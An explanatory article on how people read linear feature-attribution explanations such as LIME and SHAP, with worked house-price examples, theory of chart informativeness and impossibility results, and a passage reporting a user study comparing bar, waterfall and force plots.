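# How well people read linear explanations of AI models, and which way of drawing them tells readers most

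## What a linear explanation states and how it is drawn

A linear explanation accounts for one output of a machine learning model as a sum of parts, one for each input, or feature. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the explanation might list income, age and existing debt, each with a positive or negative number beside it. Software usually draws these numbers as bars, arrows or coloured words. Linear explanations are among the most common tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to make complex models understandable to people. Their readers range from data scientists looking for faults in a model to people with no technical training. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tested how people interpret these charts and whether some ways of drawing the numbers work better than others.

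The numbers have to come before the charts, because two charts that look the same can show different quantities.

### A straight line near one case

A simple model needs no separate explanation. If a model prices houses by adding 3 for every room and subtracting 2 for every kilometre from the city centre, those two numbers describe how it prices every house. A neural network, or a model made of two thousand decision trees, can't be described so briefly. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed treating the explanation of such a model as a second model that approximates the first and is simple enough to read.

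The stand-in cannot match a complex model everywhere. It can often match it near one case, for the same reason that a short stretch of a curve looks straight. Take a model that predicts a house's price, in tens of thousands of euros, from its distance $d$ to the centre in kilometres and its number of rooms $r$:

$$\text{price} = 10d - d^2 + 3r$$

The price rises with distance up to 5 km and falls beyond that. The house is 7 km out and has 5 rooms, so the model predicts 70 − 49 + 15 = 36. (Real models are far more complicated, but this one is small enough for a reader to check every number by hand.) No single straight line fits both the rise and the fall, but a line that drops by 4 per kilometre fits closely between 6 and 8 km.

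### LIME: alter, query, weight, fit

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) turned this idea into a general procedure called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME runs the model without needing access to its internals. The procedure has four steps.

1. Alter the case many times over. For a text, LIME deletes words at random; for an image, it greys out patches; for a row of a table, it changes the values.
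2. Query the model on every altered copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight, large if the copy is close to the original case and small if it is far away.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the features to the recorded outputs, with errors on close copies counting for more.

The result of the last step is the linear surrogate. In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

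Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the case, and $g$ is a linear surrogate from the candidate set $G$. Each $z$ is an altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ is that copy in a form people can read, such as a list of the remaining words. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the copy and the case grows, and the width $\sigma$ controls how quickly. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of features because they reasoned that nobody can take in hundreds of weights.

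For the house, suppose LIME makes just three copies, all with 5 rooms, at 6, 7 and 8 km. The model's outputs are 39, 36 and 31. The straight line that best fits these points falls by 4 per kilometre, so the coefficient of distance is −4. This coefficient is the amount by which the surrogate's output changes when distance rises by one unit. It equals the slope of the model's own curve at 7 km, which is 10 − 2 × 7. Doing the same for rooms gives a coefficient of 3.

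Now suppose the copies lie at 1, 3, 7 and 9 km and all have the same weight. The outputs are 24, 36, 36 and 24, so the best line is flat and the coefficient of distance is 0. The model and the house are the same as before, but the coefficient has changed because it depends on what counts as "near", a setting that someone has to choose. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that where a model bends sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggested estimating the surrogate's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the model, and showing that estimate to the user. LIME's software returns such a score, which would be zero for the flat line.

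There is a further catch, and it affects most LIME charts of tabular data. According to the documentation of LIME, the software by default sorts every continuous feature into quartiles, four bins that each hold a quarter of the data. The surrogate then works with yes-or-no facts such as "distance is between 5 and 7.5 km", and the number on the bar belongs to that fact. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the number is. When the weights are nearly equal and the altered copies numerous, it comes to

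$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{feature } j \text{ in the case's bin}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\Bigr)$$

with $p$ the number of bins, normally four. Suppose the data contain four distances, 1, 3, 7 and 9 km, one to a bin. The distance part of the price, $10d - d^2$, is then 9, 21, 21 and 9, with a mean of 15. The house's own bin has 21, so LIME's bar for distance is 4/3 × (21 − 15) = +8. An equivalent way to get there is to subtract the average of the other three bins, 13, from 21.

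So the bar is positive even though the price falls with every further metre. A house at 3 km, where the price is rising, would get the same +8. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that the explanation depends only on which bins the case falls into, so a house at 5.1 km, where the curve is almost level, gets the same bar as one at 7.4 km, where it drops steeply. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), says that with binning "we lose the obvious link with the gradient of the function". Switching the binning off does not fully restore the link, because the software still centres its altered copies on the mean of the data unless the user changes that setting too. In the example, the mean is 5 km, where the curve peaks.

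### SHAP: dividing up a prediction

SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee proposed, builds on game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a solution to the problem of dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's prediction for this case and its average prediction, which is called the base value.

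The method needs some way to evaluate the model when it "knows" only some of the features. Write $v(S)$ for the model's expected output when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest vary as they do in some background data. The attribution of feature $i$, out of $M$ features, is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\subseteq\, F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

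The term in brackets is how much adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$ changes the expected output. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. A feature's attribution is therefore the average change in expected output from adding it, taken over all possible orderings.

For the house, suppose again that the background distances are 1, 3, 7 and 9 km, and that the mean number of rooms is 4. With no features known, the expected price is 15 + 3 × 4 = 27, which is the base value. The expected price rises to 21 + 12 = 33 if only the distance is known, to 15 + 15 = 30 if only the number of rooms is known, and to 36, the prediction, if both are known. Distance adds 33 − 27 = 6 if it is included first and 36 − 30 = 6 if it is included second, so its attribution is +6. The attribution for rooms is +3 in either order.

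The order makes no difference here because the model adds a distance part to a rooms part. It matters when features interact. For example, a model might add 8 to the price only if a house has both a garden and a garage. If the background houses have neither, whichever feature comes second gets the whole 8, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 4.

In both examples the base value plus all attributions equals the prediction (27 + 6 + 3 = 36), a property called additivity. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley's formula is the only one that combines additivity with two other conditions. The first is that a missing feature gets an attribution of zero. The second is that a feature's attribution never shrinks when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. LIME does not guarantee these properties, so its bars may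 not add up to the prediction. But Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's fitting procedure yields the Shapley values when the altered copies are weighted by a different rule. They called this version Kernel SHAP.

Researchers also linearize language models. One way is to fix the attention patterns, which are the weights a model uses to mix information from different words, at their values for one text. The attention layers then act as linear maps, so researchers can trace how much each word adds to their output.

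### A positive bar beside a negative slope

The house now has a coefficient of −4 and an attribution of +6 for the same feature, and both are right. The coefficient describes how the price responds to another kilometre near 7 km. It is negative because 7 km is already past the best distance. The attribution describes how this house's distance affects its price relative to the distances in the background data. It is positive because 7 km is a good distance compared with those of the four background houses, one of which is too close in and another too far out.

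| Number for distance | Value | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fitted at 6, 7 and 8 km | −4 per km | One kilometre more with one less, near the house |
| Surrogate fitted at 1, 3, 7 and 9 km | 0 per km | The far half of the range with the near half |
| LIME with its default bins | +8 | The house's bin with the other three bins |
| SHAP with four background distances | +6 | The house with the average over the background |
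| SHAP with one reference house (5 km, 4 rooms) | −4 | The house with that one reference |

The sign of the distance bar in the last row depends on the reference. Some implementations compare the case with a single typical input instead of averaging over many. At the mean distance of 5 km, the distance part of the price reaches its peak of 25. Compared with that reference, the house's distance lowers the price by 4 and the base value becomes 37, so the bar changes sign. The contributions still add up to the prediction: 37 − 4 + 3 = 36. The −4 matches the slope only by coincidence, because it is a total for two kilometres and the slope is a rate per kilometre.

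Sarpong and Commey (2026) organize their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, around such choices, including the reference and what it means for a feature to be "absent". A program can replace the absent feature with background values regardless of the rest of the case, or only with values that plausibly go with the features that are present. The two approaches give the same result when features are independent. If houses farther out tend to have more rooms, the results differ, and some of the credit for rooms can move to distance. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A chart of attributions is therefore incomplete without the method and the reference.

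Even a purely linear model can be explained with different numbers. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives two natural candidates for a feature's attribution, the coefficient $w_j$ for the model as a whole and the product $w_j x_j$ for a single case. If the features are independent, SHAP gives a third, $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, which is the coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean. For the rooms of the example house, these are 3, 15 and 3. The first and last agree only because the house has exactly one room more than average. If it had 3 rooms, the SHAP attribution would be −3, but an extra room would still add 3 to the price.

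### The same numbers in different charts

The plainest way to present SHAP's result for the house is a table.

| Item | Feature value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 27 |
| Distance | 7 km | +6 |
| Rooms | 5 | +3 |
| Prediction | | 36 |

A bar chart shows only the middle two rows. From a vertical line at zero, a bar for distance extends 6 units to the right, and below it a bar for rooms extends 3 units to the right. Negative attributions would extend to the left. Lengths are easy to compare because all bars start from the same line, but the chart leaves out the base value and the prediction unless someone prints them beside it. LIME's standard output is also a bar chart of this type, with the bin written next to each bar. The colours can confuse anyone who uses both tools, because LIME's charts for tables use green for positive and red for negative, while SHAP's charts use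 red for positive and blue for negative.

In a waterfall plot, each bar begins where the last one ended. According to the documentation of SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the reader starts at the base value at the bottom and works upwards to the largest attribution at the top. For the house, the rooms bar runs from 27 to 30, and the distance bar above it runs from 30 to 36. The plot makes additivity visible, but it also suggests a sequence of events, which can mislead. The halfway point of 30 happens to be meaningful because it is the expected price of a house with 5 rooms at an unknown distance. In the garden and garage example, the halfway point would be 4, although that model only ever adds 0 or 8.

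The same documentation has a real example similar to the house one. A model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and for one person a capital gain of 2,174 dollars has a large negative bar. The documentation warns that the plot cannot show the effect of changing the capital gain, because it has data on only one person. A separate scatter plot shows that a small gain lowers the prediction more than no gain does. The bars are in log-odds, a scale for probabilities on which zero means even chances, so a bar of length 1 does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) points out that when a model chooses among several classes, each feature has a separate attribution for every class, and a single row of bars can no longer hold them.

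The force plot shows the same information as the waterfall in a single horizontal bar, with red segments for positive contributions and blue for negative ones (*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, 2025). Lundberg and Lee (2016) introduced it in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. They based it on an analogy with physical force, in which red segments push the output to the right and blue segments push it to the left. For the house, the bar is entirely red and runs from 27 to 36, with one segment of length 6, another of length 3, and the prediction at the right-hand end.

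A house with 3 rooms has a base value of 27, attributions of +6 and −3, and a prediction of 30. SHAP's current layout puts positive segments (red) to the left of the prediction and negative ones (blue) to the right, so red covers 24 to 30 and blue covers 30 to 33. The base value falls in the middle of the red. To get from 27 to 30, the reader has to subtract the blue length from the red. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that putting positive features on the left reverses the convention of the other charts.

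Explanations that score words or pixels are usually drawn as heatmaps, which use gradations of colour to show attribution (*See What I Mean?*, 2025). In an estate agent's text, "seven kilometres from the centre" might be in strong red and "five rooms" in a paler red. The reader sees at once which words get credit, but has to judge how much from the shade. Some versions leave out information on purpose. To explain an image classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues showed only the patches that counted towards a class and greyed out the rest, including evidence against it. For text, they coloured the words and added a bar chart of the most important ones. In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, but the coloured words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic.

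Unlike all of these, the beeswarm plot shows many cases together. Each feature has a row, and each case is a dot in that row. According to the documentation of SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the dot's horizontal position is the attribution and its colour is the feature's value, with blue for low and red for high. By default, the features with the largest average absolute attribution come first. In the distance row for the four background distances, the dots for 1 and 9 km lie at −6 and those for 3 and 7 km at +6, so blue and red appear at both ends. Distance matters a good deal to this model but has no overall direction, which a beeswarm plot can show and a ranking of features by importance cannot. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) warns against claiming that such a feature "raises" or "lowers" the output.

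### Three things a reader might be able to do

A reader of the house's waterfall plot may succeed at one task and fail at another, so the experimenter's choice of task matters a great deal.

The most basic ability is reading the chart. A person with this ability can say that distance has the larger bar, that this bar is positive, and that the two bars add up to 9. All of this is in the drawing, so they can answer without knowing what an attribution is.

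Knowing what the quantity means is harder. Readers must understand that +6 is relative to a base value, that another background would give another number, and that the bar does not show how one more kilometre would change the prediction. The chart therefore cannot answer "Does the price go up if the house is farther out?", yet 91% of the participants in the study by Collaris and colleagues inferred the effect of an increase from the bars. Even a correct reading of the slope would concern only the model. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attributions describe associations and support causal claims only under assumptions that users seldom state. SHAP and LIME examine only the model, so they do not by themselves show a homeowner how a new bedroom would change the sale price.

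The third ability is predicting the model's output. In forward simulation, a person sees a new case and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts how the output changes after someone alters an input. For example, if the house is moved to 8 km, the model's price drops to 31. A reader who used the local coefficient of −4 would predict 32, which is close, while a reader who mistook the +6 bar for a slope would expect the price to rise. The coefficient also becomes inaccurate if the house is moved far enough. At 3 km it implies a price of 52, but the model predicts 36.

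Experiments do not always test these abilities separately. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) separates comprehending an explanation from predicting the model, but its comprehension questions covered how feature values can raise or lower the probability that a model labels an apartment "low-price". Such questions can end up being about a change that the bar in the chart does not describe. Prior knowledge also makes comprehension hard to measure, because people can answer correctly without using the chart. Many would guess that a house is worth less the farther it is from the centre, and for this house they would be right.

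## What it would mean for one chart to be the most informative

One chart can be more informative than another only for a particular purpose and reader. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to define the value of any explanation as how much it improves the decisions of the person who gets it. When comparing charts, it helps to separate what they contain from how hard they are to read.

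### A task, a score and an ideal reader

The framework begins with a decision task, defined by the possible actions, the possible states of the world, how likely each state is beforehand, and a score for every combination of action and state. In one example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy for a patient who may have a disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping it scores the same amount, between 0 and 1, either way.

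Next comes an ideal reader, who knows how often each piece of evidence goes with each state, updates the odds by Bayes' rule, and always picks the action with the best expected score. Write $V$ for the evidence, $s$ for the state, $a$ for the action and $u$ for the score. The ideal reader's average score is then

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \mid v}\,[u(a,s)]\Bigr], \qquad R_\varnothing = \max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,[u(a,s)]$$

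where $R_\varnothing$ is the score of an ideal reader with no evidence about the individual case. Nobody who sees only $V$ can average more than $R_V$, so it sets a ceiling for human readers. Guo and colleagues use it to define two of their three values of an explanation.

The theoretic value is $R_X - R_\varnothing$, where $X$ stands for the features of the case. It measures how much a perfect reader gains by looking at individual cases instead of treating them all alike. On a set of hospital records with chest X-rays, with a score of 0.5 for skipping the biopsy, it was about 0.12, or about a quarter of the score without evidence. The calculation first had to group similar X-rays, because if every image is unique, the perfect reader knows the answer for each one and $R_X$ is perfect but meaningless. If the theoretic value is close to zero, there is little reason to expect any explanation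 to help with the task.

The human-complementary value measures the useful information in the features that people's decisions do not already reflect. It is $R_X - R_{A^H}$, where $A^H$ stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. For $R_{A^H}$, the ideal reader gets these decisions as evidence and makes the best possible use of them. Physicians who were wrong every time would therefore have a very high $R_{A^H}$, because the ideal reader would do the opposite of what they decided.

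The behavioural value is the difference in real people's average scores with and without the explanation. Measuring it requires a randomized experiment. It can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only the prior odds. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling participants the odds could have helped them. They also applied all three values to two earlier experiments.

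The theoretic value is the same for every explanation, so it cannot be used to rank charts. Guo and colleagues therefore split this value into the part that an explanation conveys by itself and the part that a reader can get only from the features. In the X-ray task, similar past cases conveyed more by themselves than LIME or SHAP did, though all three fell well short of the total. Two charts that show the same numbers also get the same split, so only the behavioural value can be used to rank them.

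### Why an ideal reader gains nothing from an explanation

Suppose the reader already has the features $x$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$, and that software computes the explanation $z$ from these two by a fixed rule. Then $x$ and $\hat{y}$ determine $z$ completely, whatever the state of the world. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = \frac{p(z \mid x, \hat{y}, s)\; p(s \mid x, \hat{y})}{p(z \mid x, \hat{y})} = p(s \mid x, \hat{y})$$

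because both of the probabilities of $z$ equal 1. The reader's odds stay the same, so the best action and its expected score stay the same too.

Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the state, the original signal is at least as valuable for every decision task. A reader with $x$ and $\hat{y}$ can compute $z$, and a reader with all three can ignore $z$, so the two signals are equally valuable.

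The same argument makes the prediction redundant for an ideal reader who has all the model's inputs. Real physicians do look at predictions. Giving people an explanation assumes that they fall short of the ideal, and Guo and colleagues describe two ways they might: they may perceive the features imprecisely, or they may arrive at the right odds but choose badly. An explanation can help with the first problem if people can work out how it relates to the answer more easily than they can for the raw features.

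*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) had already used an ideal reader to separate these two errors in chart experiments. Misjudging where a bar ends is an error in extracting information, while reading the bar correctly and still taking the worse action is an error in choosing. A clearer drawing mainly addresses the first error.

The proof depends on the fixed rule. If the reader wants to learn about the model itself, $z$ also depends on something the reader does not know. Many models would predict a price of 36 for a house with 5 rooms, 7 km from the centre. A base value of 27 with attributions of +6 and +3 is compatible with only some of them, so even an ideal reader can learn something about the model from an explanation. How much the reader can learn depends on which numbers the chart includes.

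### The same numbers with more or less work

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence between representations. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other.

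Larkin and Simon divided the reader's work into search, recognition and inference. Search means finding the relevant items, which may be far apart in a list but next to each other in a diagram. Recognition means noticing a pattern, such as a smooth curve or a maximum, which people can see at once in a graph but not in a table of the same coordinates. Inference means drawing a conclusion from what one has found, and Larkin and Simon thought the format mattered less for this step.

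The table, waterfall plot and force plot for the house are informationally equivalent if the reader can read the scales precisely, because all three give the base value, both attributions and the prediction. They take different amounts of work to read. With a force plot, the reader may have to subtract to find a step that a waterfall plot shows directly. A plain bar chart is not equivalent to any of them because it leaves out the base value.

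How much this omission matters depends on the question. Suppose a reader has to say whether the model's price for the house exceeds 30. Before seeing a chart, the reader knows only that the base value is equally likely to be 20 or 27. The attributions sum to 9, so the price is either 29 or 36. The bar chart looks the same in both cases, so even an ideal reader will be right only half the time. The waterfall plot shows both the base value and the price, so an ideal reader will always be right.

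| Question | Ideal reader with the bar chart | Ideal reader with the waterfall plot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the prediction exceed 30? | 50% correct | 100% correct |
| Does the prediction exceed 25? | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Which feature counts most, by size of attribution? | 100% correct | 100% correct |

With a threshold of 25, the waterfall plot has no advantage, because both possible prices are above it. The advantage also disappears if the software prints either the base value or the prediction beside the bars, since the reader can get one from the other by adding or subtracting 9. An experiment that compares a waterfall plot with an unlabelled bar chart therefore varies the information shown as well as the way it is drawn.

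Blackwell's theorem generalizes the example. A reader can draw the bar chart from the waterfall plot by sliding each bar back to zero, but can't draw the waterfall plot from the bar chart alone. For an ideal reader, the waterfall plot is therefore at least as good for every task and better for some, which makes it more informative in a strict sense. All charts that carry the full set of numbers tie for most informative in this sense, however different they look.

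Human readers can still do much better with one of these charts than with another, and their training matters as much as the drawing. Larkin and Simon mention that Serbs and Croats speak nearly identical languages but had great difficulty reading each other's newspapers, because one used the Cyrillic alphabet and the other the Roman. They also explain that physics students often refuse to draw diagrams because a diagram is of little use to a student who hasn't learned to reason from it. Similarly, a waterfall plot is of little use to someone who doesn't know that each bar starts where the last one ended.

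### Which chart should be easiest to read

In 1984, the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked the visual judgments that graphs require by how accurately people make them. Position along a common scale comes first, followed by position along separate but identical scales, then length, direction and angle, then area, then volume and curvature, and finally shading and colour saturation. Visualization researchers still rely on this work. For example, *Graphical Perception of Icon Arrays versus Bar Charts for Value Comparisons* (Kandel, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the finding that people read bars more accurately than areas, angles and colours.

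The ranking puts the ordinary bar chart first for comparing two attributions, because all its bars start at zero and the reader only has to compare where they end. Waterfall and force plots come next, since their bars start at different points and the reader has to compare lengths. Heatmaps come last because the reader has to compare shades. The order changes if the task is to read off the prediction, because waterfall and force plots mark it as a position on a scale, while an ordinary bar chart does not show it.

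Cleveland and McGill ranked judgments within graphs, so their ranking doesn't cover tables. Iris Vessey's 1991 theory of cognitive fit covers both. It holds that people solve a problem best when the format suits the kind of thinking the task requires. Graphs suit spatial tasks, such as comparing sizes or spotting a trend, and tables suit symbolic tasks, such as looking up an exact value.

| Task | Order predicted by perceptual ranking | Order predicted by cognitive fit |
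|---|---|---|
| Find the larger of two attributions | Bar chart, then waterfall and force plots, then heatmap | Charts before the table |
| Judge whether the prediction is far above the base value | Waterfall and force plots before the heatmap; plain bar chart unusable | Waterfall and force plots before the table |
| State the exact attribution for rooms | Bar chart, then waterfall and force plots, then heatmap | Table before the charts |

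Under either theory, the best format depends on the task, so neither predicts that one format will be best overall. The differences between formats should also shrink when the software prints the numbers on the bars, because the chart is then partly a table.

Accurate reading does not guarantee good decisions either. Kandel and colleagues ran two online experiments on health risks shown as bars or icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols with some coloured in. Participants estimated the difference between two percentages in one experiment and chose between two drugs in the other. Icon arrays supported both accurate estimates and correct decisions, although reading them can involve judging area, which people do less accurately than judging length. However, the designs that led to more accurate estimates did not always lead to better decisions, and results differed between people with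 low and high literacy.

Both theories have a larger gap when applied to attributions. They cover how well people read a quantity from a display, but not the mistake of thinking that the +6 for distance means the price rises with each extra kilometre.

### What redrawing cannot add

Even an ideal reader cannot always tell from a chart whether the price rises or falls farther out. Suppose a second model gives the same prices as the first at the four background distances of 1, 3, 7 and 9 km, but its price rises by 4 between 7 and 8 km and then drops steeply towards 9 km. SHAP runs the model only at the background distances, so it gives the house the same base value of 27, the same attributions and the same prediction of 36. Any chart of these numbers is therefore identical for the two models, but the house's price at 8 km would be 31 under the first model and 40 under the second.

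Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem applies to methods that satisfy both additivity, which they call completeness, and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate one-feature parts, each feature's attribution depends only on its own part. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the case.

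The proof constructs models like the second one above. It keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and adjusts the model elsewhere until the feature has the required attribution. For any attribution and any behaviour near the case, some model in the class has both, provided that the class is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions and the background data include values farther away.

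A reader might use the attribution to guess whether the output rises or falls with the feature. By the theorem, the reader's chance of being right on the hardest rising model and the chance on the hardest falling model add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The same limit applies to guessing whether the model responds to a feature at all.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions may be more reliable for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to address this objection in two ways. They first looked at a simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under their assumptions about the background data, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ differs from that of the slope for more than a quarter of the models.

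They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. To get the true answers, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and reran the network. Guesses based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better on the images. Their version of LIME used altered copies that were close to the original case, so its good results may not apply to the software's default version, which sorts features into bins.

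The theorem does not apply to linear models. A reader who knows that a model is linear and that its features are independent can find a feature's coefficient by dividing its SHAP attribution by its difference from its mean, unless that difference is zero. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. Assuming a known limit on how fast the output can change, they calculated that about 20,000 queries would be enough to detect a model's response to any of ten features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

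Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start instead from what the reader knows about the model. The reader has a set of models that might be the real one, and the prediction rules out those that give a different output for this case. An explanation is informative if, with positive probability, it further narrows the combinations of outputs that the remaining models can produce on a random sample of other cases.

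By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. A deep enough tree can produce any outputs on the sample and still have the required SHAP values, by using tiny regions that contain none of the sampled cases. Seeing any finite number of explanations does not help. SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth. Günther and colleagues add that presenting an explanation differently cannot supply information the explanation lacks.

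Günther and colleagues' criterion is strict because it requires an explanation to make some behaviour impossible, not just unlikely. A reader with good reason to think the model has no such odd regions could still learn something from a SHAP chart, and they leave a probabilistic version of the criterion for future work. They also accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging. For high-stakes uses, they suggest adding information about how simple or stable the model is. A note that the tree has at most four levels might therefore help a reader more than any rearrangement of the bars.

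Even the question "Which feature counts most?" has a certain answer only for a single trained model. If two features are strongly correlated, retraining the model from a different random starting point can swap their order. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, point out that no ranking can then match each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. A chart of one model's attributions would therefore show a difference between features that their method reports as tied.

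### What averaging over cases removes

A common way to show how a model works overall is a bar chart of averages. For each feature, the software averages the size of its attributions across all cases, ignoring their signs. This stops positive and negative attributions from cancelling out, but it also hides the fact that a feature such as the house's distance can raise some predictions and lower others.

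Averages also don't show how the attributions are spread. Suppose one feature adds or subtracts 1 in each of 100 cases, while another adds 10 in ten cases and nothing in the other ninety. Both get a bar of length 1. Anyone with the individual attributions can compute the averages, but not the reverse, so in Blackwell's terms the chart of averages can never be more informative for an ideal reader. People may still prefer it to looking through thousands of waterfall plots.

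In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) showed with real data that a feature's rank can depend on how its attributions are summarized. They trained a model to predict whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. Capital gain ranked third by average absolute attribution, at 0.73, but was among the three largest attributions for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours averaged just 0.43 but made the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by the average but second by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest attribution, because a few people had extreme losses.

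Okeson and colleagues proposed showing several rankings side by side: the average, the range, the range without the top and bottom 5%, and how often a feature makes the top three. Seven developers who tried this became less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped, since the average alone had made them overconfident. One developer used the differences between the rankings of capital gain to find outliers in the data. Several worried about the extra time.

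A feature whose SHAP values average zero may still be unsafe to remove. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example in which the data points lie on a ring in a plane and the two features are a point's coordinates. The model's output clearly depends on the first coordinate, yet that coordinate's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring. This can happen because SHAP combines coordinates from different points and so runs the model on points off the ring, where the model's outputs can cancel the effect.

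They solve this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the averages also cover combinations of features off the ring. They proved that if a feature's average absolute SHAP value is small on the shuffled data, removing the feature has little effect on the model's predictions.

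## Experiments showing the same attributions in different charts

Theories of chart reading suggest that a waterfall plot should help with totals and that plain bars should be at least as good for comparing features. In 2026, Collaris and colleagues drew the same SHAP attributions as a bar chart, a waterfall plot and a force plot, and quizzed people on them. They expected the waterfall and force plots to do better than the bar chart. Neither did, and the force plot did worse on some questions, so they tentatively suggested using bar charts. The results are useful, but they support this advice less firmly than it might seem.

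### Two houses and nine questions

The model predicted house prices from a well-known 1970s Boston dataset with twelve features, such as the crime rate, the number of rooms and the tax rate. It was a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Collaris and colleagues picked two houses at random and kept close to the chart designs that SHAP's software produces.

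Collaris and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone had at least a bachelor's degree and earned £3 for about 25 minutes. Of the 284 people who responded, 267 passed the attention checks. Each person saw two of the three charts, one for each house, and answered the same nine questions both times. They varied which chart and which house came first.

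| Type | What the questions asked |
|---|---|
| Basic (2) | Which feature is the most important; which is among the three most or least important |
| Sign (4) | Which features have a positive or negative impact; which is, say, the second most important negative one; which would raise the price if the model did not consider them; what happens to the price if a feature increases |
| Additivity (3) | What effect two features have together; which of four features would put the price above a stated amount; which minimal set out of all twelve would do so |

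Two of the additivity questions need a starting price, which a plain bar chart doesn't show. Even someone who reads charts perfectly could therefore do better on those questions with the other two charts.

The additivity questions also treat the bars as amounts that a reader can add one at a time. This is correct arithmetic for the chart, but the model doesn't always behave that way, as the garden and garage example showed. A participant who thought about the model instead of the chart could lose marks.

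### The scores as percentages

Collaris and colleagues analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which adds up coefficients to get a number $x$ and converts it into a probability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

For a basic question with a bar chart, $x$ is 1.94, which gives a score of 87%. Switching to the force plot subtracts 0.74, which leaves 1.20, or 77%. Keeping the bar chart but switching to a sign question subtracts 2.18, which leaves −0.24, or 44%. Doing this for every combination of question and chart gives approximate scores for a typical participant, averaged over the two orders in which people saw the charts.

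| Questions | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Sign | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The type of question affected scores far more than the type of chart did. Bar chart readers scored 43 percentage points lower on sign questions than on basic ones, while the largest gap between two charts on the same type of question was 16 points.

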